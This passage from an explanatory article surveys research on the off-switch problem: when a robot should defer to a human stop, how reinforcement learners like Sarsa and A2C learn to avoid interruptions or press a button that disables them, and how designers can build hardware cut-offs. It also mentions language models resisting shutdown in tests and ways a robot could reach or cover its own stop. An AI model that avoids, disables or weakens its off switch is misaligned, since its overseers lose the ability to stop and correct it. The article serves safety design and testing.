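A designer also cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. If a robot that is right 90% of the time believes it is right only 60% of the time, it will defer to someone who errs 30% of the time and score 6 points instead of 8. If it believes it is right 99% of the time, it will refuse to defer to someone who errs 5% of the time and score 8 instead of 8.5. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell's team, robots did best when their uncertainty matched the evidence, and forcing them to defer lowered their performance more when they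 had more actions to choose from.

### Two kinds of human error

A bell curve and a smooth error rate are convenient, but real beliefs and mistakes may look different. Wängberg and colleagues show that for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, the robot's best choice depends on just five numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the action is good, *G* its average benefit if it is good and *H* its average harm if it is bad. Let *a* be the chance that the person stops a good action, and *b* the chance that they allow a bad one. Deferring is then worth

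*p* × (1 − *a*) × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *b* × *H*

The main theorem as printed has a wrong subscript in the last term, but its proof has the right one. For the papers, the value of deferring is 9 − 9*a* − *b*, where *a* is the share of good actions the person blocks and *b* is the share of bad actions the person allows. Blocking good actions lowers the value nine times as much as allowing the same share of bad ones, because good actions are nine times as common. If the robot acts alone, the value is 8. A nervous person who catches every mistake but also blocks 12% of good actions brings it down to 7.92, so the robot does better by acting alone. With someone who never blocks a good action but misses half the bad ones, the value is 8.5, so the robot does better by deferring.

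The ranking changes when the harm is severe. If a bad action is worth −1,000 instead of −10, acting alone is worth 9 − 100 = −91, so the robot's best alternative to deferring is to switch itself off, which is worth zero. Deferring to the nervous person is now well above that, at 7.92, but deferring to someone who misses half the bad actions is worse than switching off, at 9 − 50 = −41.

Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken person as someone who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon call this counterintuitive in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), although the calculation comes out the same when there are only two options. Their more important objection is that the robot in the earlier version never learns what the person wants.

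In Benavoli and colleagues' game, the person first sends the robot a set of preferences. For example, someone might compare pairs of risottos made with different amounts of butter. The robot uses the answers to estimate how much the person would like any other amount. It can then cook a new recipe, keep the old one, or defer. As in the original game, if the person is fallible, the robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain.

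They also tested four ways of estimating preferences in 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 imperfect answers from the person. Three of the methods tracked how uncertain the estimate was, and robots using them sometimes deferred. The fourth kept only the best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and robots using it never deferred.

Questions may also take time or annoy the owner. If each question about the papers loses *c* points for this, the robot should defer only when *e* is below (1 − *c*)/10. At *c* = 0.5 the limit falls from 10% to 5%, and above *c* = 1 the robot shouldn't ask even a perfect judge. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value the off switch shouldn't penalize the robot for messages. But if the robot asks about everything, its owner may soon approve requests without reading them, much as nurses may stop reading the warnings on infusion pumps.

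### Obedience and value

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers what the person wants from all the orders so far and acts on that. If the person sometimes gives orders that don't serve their own interests, the second robot can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen anyway. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, although it also learns more slowly.

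This result assumes that the robot's model covers everything the person cares about. Suppose a robot vacuum models its owner as caring about dirt, time and battery life, but not noise. The owner stops it at 8 p.m. because a baby has fallen asleep. No combination of preferences about those three things makes stopping halfway the best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and carries on. In simulations by Milli's team, robots whose models left out something relevant obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included something irrelevant obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

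Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards models with too many features. They also propose a check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders, whatever they are, and records how often its model could explain them. If the model often fails to explain them, it probably lacks something important and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations this helped robots with incomplete models and did not hurt the others' performance in the long run. Ten orders may not be enough at home, because a robot vacuum could easily receive ten daytime orders before the first one about a sleeping baby.

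### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may do better by not deferring, even when the person reasons without error.

One of their examples involves a software assistant that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, but the person doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth zero, and running it has these values:

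| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so they refuse and get 0. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so they agree. The average over both versions is therefore 1.

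The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and waiting for permission only when the code is modern. Legacy code is then worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1. A person who knows the assistant's habits can infer from a request for permission that the code is modern, so they refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5. The average rises to 1.75 because the person learns from the request which kind of code the assistant has.

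It would work better still for the assistant to tell the person which type of code it had. The person would then run the code only on the matching version, for an average of (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best strategies when the assistant can pass on everything it has observed.

Partial improvements in what the person knows can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three operating system versions, the assistant always waits if the person knows only the first digit of the version number. When the person learns the full number, the best strategy is for the assistant to act alone on one type of code. The average value rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person has less control. Letting the assistant send a few more kinds of message can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. For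 a household robot, a request such as "Shall I move the pan?" should include what the robot's sensors show, for instance that the pan is at 180°C.

### What the designer should allow

In all these games, the robot's best choice is by definition the best one for the person, as measured by the game's score. The score matches what the person wants only if the designer got it right. Garber and colleagues caution that it may not capture all of someone's preferences, and the robot's probabilities can also be wrong, so a person can have good reason to object when the robot acts alone.

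In the papers example, suppose the person is wrong 20% of the time. If the robot estimates a 90% chance that the papers are rubbish, it values acting at 8 and deferring at 7, so it acts. If the true chance is only 60%, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 4, so the robot's overestimate leads it to act without asking when it should defer.

A designer can allow for this mistake from outside. Making the robot defer loses one point if its model is right and gains two if the model is wrong in this way, so deferring is worthwhile if the chance of such an error exceeds one in three. Suppose instead that the error is an overlooked fire risk, with a loss of 1,000 points, and that the person would stop the robot four times out of five. Deferring then saves an average of 800 points when the model is wrong, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the error exceeds about one in 800. Few makers could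 honestly claim that their model of a stranger's kitchen has a lower chance of error than this.

The game also treats a robot that acts without asking as having escaped human control, and Benavoli and colleagues explicitly interpret a decision not to defer as disabling the off switch. A designer can separate acting without asking from disabling the switch. A real robot can clear a table without asking and still stop when someone presses its button. Asking first takes up people's time on every occasion, while a working button takes up time only when someone uses it. The case for letting the controller decide when to ask is therefore much stronger than the case for letting it decide whether the button works.

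The designer should also use the expected-loss test to decide who may stop the device, instead of leaving the controller to judge each person's competence. The pull-over button proposed earlier for passengers would suit the toddler in the car if it also called an adult.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their game, which is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. A robot with another source of information might gain by disabling the switch, finding out what it needs to know, and then deciding for itself.

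Another approach is for the robot to try to preserve people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without estimating what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose this in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They point out that games based on estimating preferences assume each person has a true set of preferences that the robot can identify, while real goals change and may be impossible to determine. By their measure, someone who can reliably bring about any one of *k* outcomes has a power of log₂ *k*. The choice between stopping a robot and letting it continue therefore gives a person a power of log₂ 2 = 1, and disabling the stop would reduce that to zero.

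Heitzig and Potham argue that a robot with this objective would accept correction without a separate rule. Their paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to a companion paper. The robot would still need an accurate model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to protect itself from harm, which could give it a new reason to resist some stops.

### How a learning controller comes to avoid interruptions

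A controller can learn to avoid stops without any model of them. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and comes to favour the actions that led to more reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so the average reward for going outside is only about 0.5. The robot learns to stay inside, although the owner considers the outside work more important.

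Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), each an estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, the controller moves the estimate a little towards what it has just experienced:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × (reward + value of the next situation)

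The learning rate *α* sets the size of the adjustment. The full rules usually also discount later rewards. Q-learning estimates the value of the next situation from the best action available there, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next.

Suppose a robot can take a long route worth 4 or enter a corridor, where driving on is worth 7 and pulling aside to wait is worth −1. On half its trips through the corridor, someone there overrides the controller and makes the robot pull aside, which reduces the trip's value by 8.

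| | Sarsa | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| After an uninterrupted trip, the value of the corridor moves towards | 7 | 7 |
| After an interrupted trip, it moves towards | −1 | 7 |
| Long-run estimate | 3 | 7 |
| Route chosen | Long | Short |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first interruption lowers Sarsa's estimate from 7 to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−1) = 6.2. As interruptions continue, the estimate moves towards 3, and once it is below 4 the robot changes route. Q-learning also records that pulling aside is worth −1, but it values the corridor by the best action there, which is still driving on. The robot therefore keeps taking the short route, even though this earns only 3 on average while the interruptions last.

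Orseau and Armstrong call a controller safely interruptible if interruptions during learning don't permanently change what it learns. It should end up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. Sarsa doesn't, but a small change fixes this by making the update use the action the controller would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed.

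Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested how two learning algorithms respond to interruption on a small grid. The simulated robot earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost one point per step. The direct path crossed a square where the robot had a 50% chance of being interrupted and held until the run ended. A longer path led over a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, which learns from the actions it takes, as Sarsa does, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not. To get this result, the researchers had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from the action the robot carried out, not the one it had proposed, a detail that a developer could easily overlook.

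The feature that makes Q-learning ignore a person's interruptions also makes it ignore some real limits on its own performance. In another of these tests, the robot could drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, after which 90% of its moves were random. Rainbow drank the whisky because it valued the rest of the trip as if it would still control every move. A version that used Sarsa's rule learned to avoid the flask.

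People may also want the robot to change its route. If they keep stopping it in the corridor because it frightens hospital patients, Sarsa's long route is the better outcome. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward already describes the task correctly, so interruptions carry no information about the task. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a stop is evidence of a mistake. A designer has to decide which assumption fits each kind of stop. A pause for a battery check should leave the robot's behaviour unchanged, but repeated stops outside the same ward should probably lead someone to revise its instructions.

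### What the guarantee requires

The theorem for Q-learning has several conditions:

- There are finitely many situations, and the robot can get from any of them to any other.
- Rewards have an upper and a lower limit.
- The learning rate shrinks over time, slowly enough for the robot to keep learning but fast enough for its estimates to settle.
- The robot tries every action in every situation again and again, without end, while choosing the best-looking action more and more often.
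- At first, the robot ignores some interruptions. The chance that it obeys one rises towards 100%.

The second-last condition rules out exploring by trial and error near a staircase, since a robot that breaks can't try again. The last is the most awkward for a safety device, because it means the robot must sometimes ignore a stop. If people always interrupted the robot in the same place and it always obeyed, it might never find out what lies beyond. Orseau and Armstrong show that the robot learns enough if it obeys with probability 1 − *c*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times it has been in that situation and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 0.1, the robot ignores one interruption in ten on its first visit and one in 100 on its hundredth. The delivery robot discussed earlier is allowed to miss at most one stop in 1,000, a level it would reach after 10,000 visits to the same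 spot.

No emergency stop should work this way. Developers can apply the schedule to routine interruptions in a simulator, where an ignored command hurts nobody, and keep the emergency stop outside the learning process. Even then, the theorem describes only what happens after unlimited learning, so developers can't use it to predict how a particular robot will behave after its first month in a home.

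### Several devices learning together

One device can also learn from the way people interrupt another. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't when Bob's car is very close, because he fears a collision. Bob's car loses a little reward for following too closely but gains more by arriving sooner, so it learns to tailgate. Adam's override still works, but he is now afraid to use it, even when there is snow on the road.

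Using a safely interruptible learning rule in each car separately does not prevent this. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that interruptions no longer distort what each car learns from a given step if every car observes what all the others do and learns the value of their combined actions. That quickly becomes impractical as the number of cars grows. Alternatively, each car can learn only from its own actions, receive a signal whenever anyone interrupts any car, and discard the data from that step.

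Discarding data can mislead a learner. If people interrupted only the trips that were about to end badly, the remaining data would make the road look safer than it is. The proof avoids this by assuming that the chance of an interruption depends on the situation and the cars' actions, but not on how the step turns out. The method also discards a larger share of the data as the fleet grows. If people interrupt each robot in 1% of steps, a group of 10 keeps about 90% of its data, a group of 100 keeps 37%, and one of 500 keeps less than 1%. Cars from competing manufacturers would also have to share the signal.

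### Which devices this concerns

Most household devices have no incentive to avoid a stop. Locks, heaters and motorized beds follow fixed rules. A typical robot vacuum plans a path using a map of walls and furniture, but it doesn't account for the chance that someone will press its button. When a stop fails on one of these devices, the cause is almost always an ordinary engineering fault.

The problem can arise without a very capable controller, though. A company might train route-planning software on the delivery times of its whole fleet. If passers-by often stop the robots on one street, deliveries there take longer and the software learns to avoid that street. This can happen even if the software has no information about stop buttons, and the company may notice only that average delivery times have improved.

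General-purpose language models are a newer concern because they can now drive robots, as GPT Astra did in the kitchen experiment described at the start. Some of these models have resisted shutdown in tests. The theorems above give little reassurance about them, because a language model doesn't choose its actions from a finite table of values learned through unlimited exploration, and it may have no reliable measure of how uncertain it is about what the person wants.

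A maker can test whether a robot avoids being stopped by sending it on 100 trips past a person who never stops it and 100 past one who stops it half the time, with a longer route available. If the robot takes the longer route much more often in the second set, it can anticipate stops and its controller is using that ability to avoid them. The maker should repeat the test after every update, since a new model or another month of learning could change the result.

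### Why the stop should act on the actuator's power

A controller's deference to a stop command depends on its estimates, and its safe interruptibility depends on its training. Opening a contactor in the motor's supply cuts the power regardless of both, even if the controller is confident in its action, has misread the person or has learned to avoid interruptions. This is the strongest reason to fit an independent power cut-off to any device whose controller plans or learns.

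The controller must also have no way to weaken the stop. It shouldn't hold the password for the remote stop, or be able to change the heartbeat timeout or send any command to the stop circuit. A language model that can write and run code needs particularly strict limits, because it might reach those settings in a way its designers didn't anticipate. If the robot has arms, the designer should check whether it can reach its own stop button, cover it or pull out a cable.

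A stop circuit separate from the controller can't prevent a robot from avoiding a stop by keeping its distance from people, turning its button towards the wall or saying that it has nearly finished. A controller that gains nothing by avoiding a stop has no incentive to do these things, so designing it to accept stops is still useful. The designer can help by not lowering the controller's score for stops or for the time they take.

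A walking robot needs power for another step or two before it can shut down safely. If the main controller manages those steps, the stop still depends on that controller carrying it out. When someone presses the button, a small separate controller should take over the legs, lower the robot using fixed rules, and then cut the power. This controller needs no goals or learning and has no preference between outcomes.
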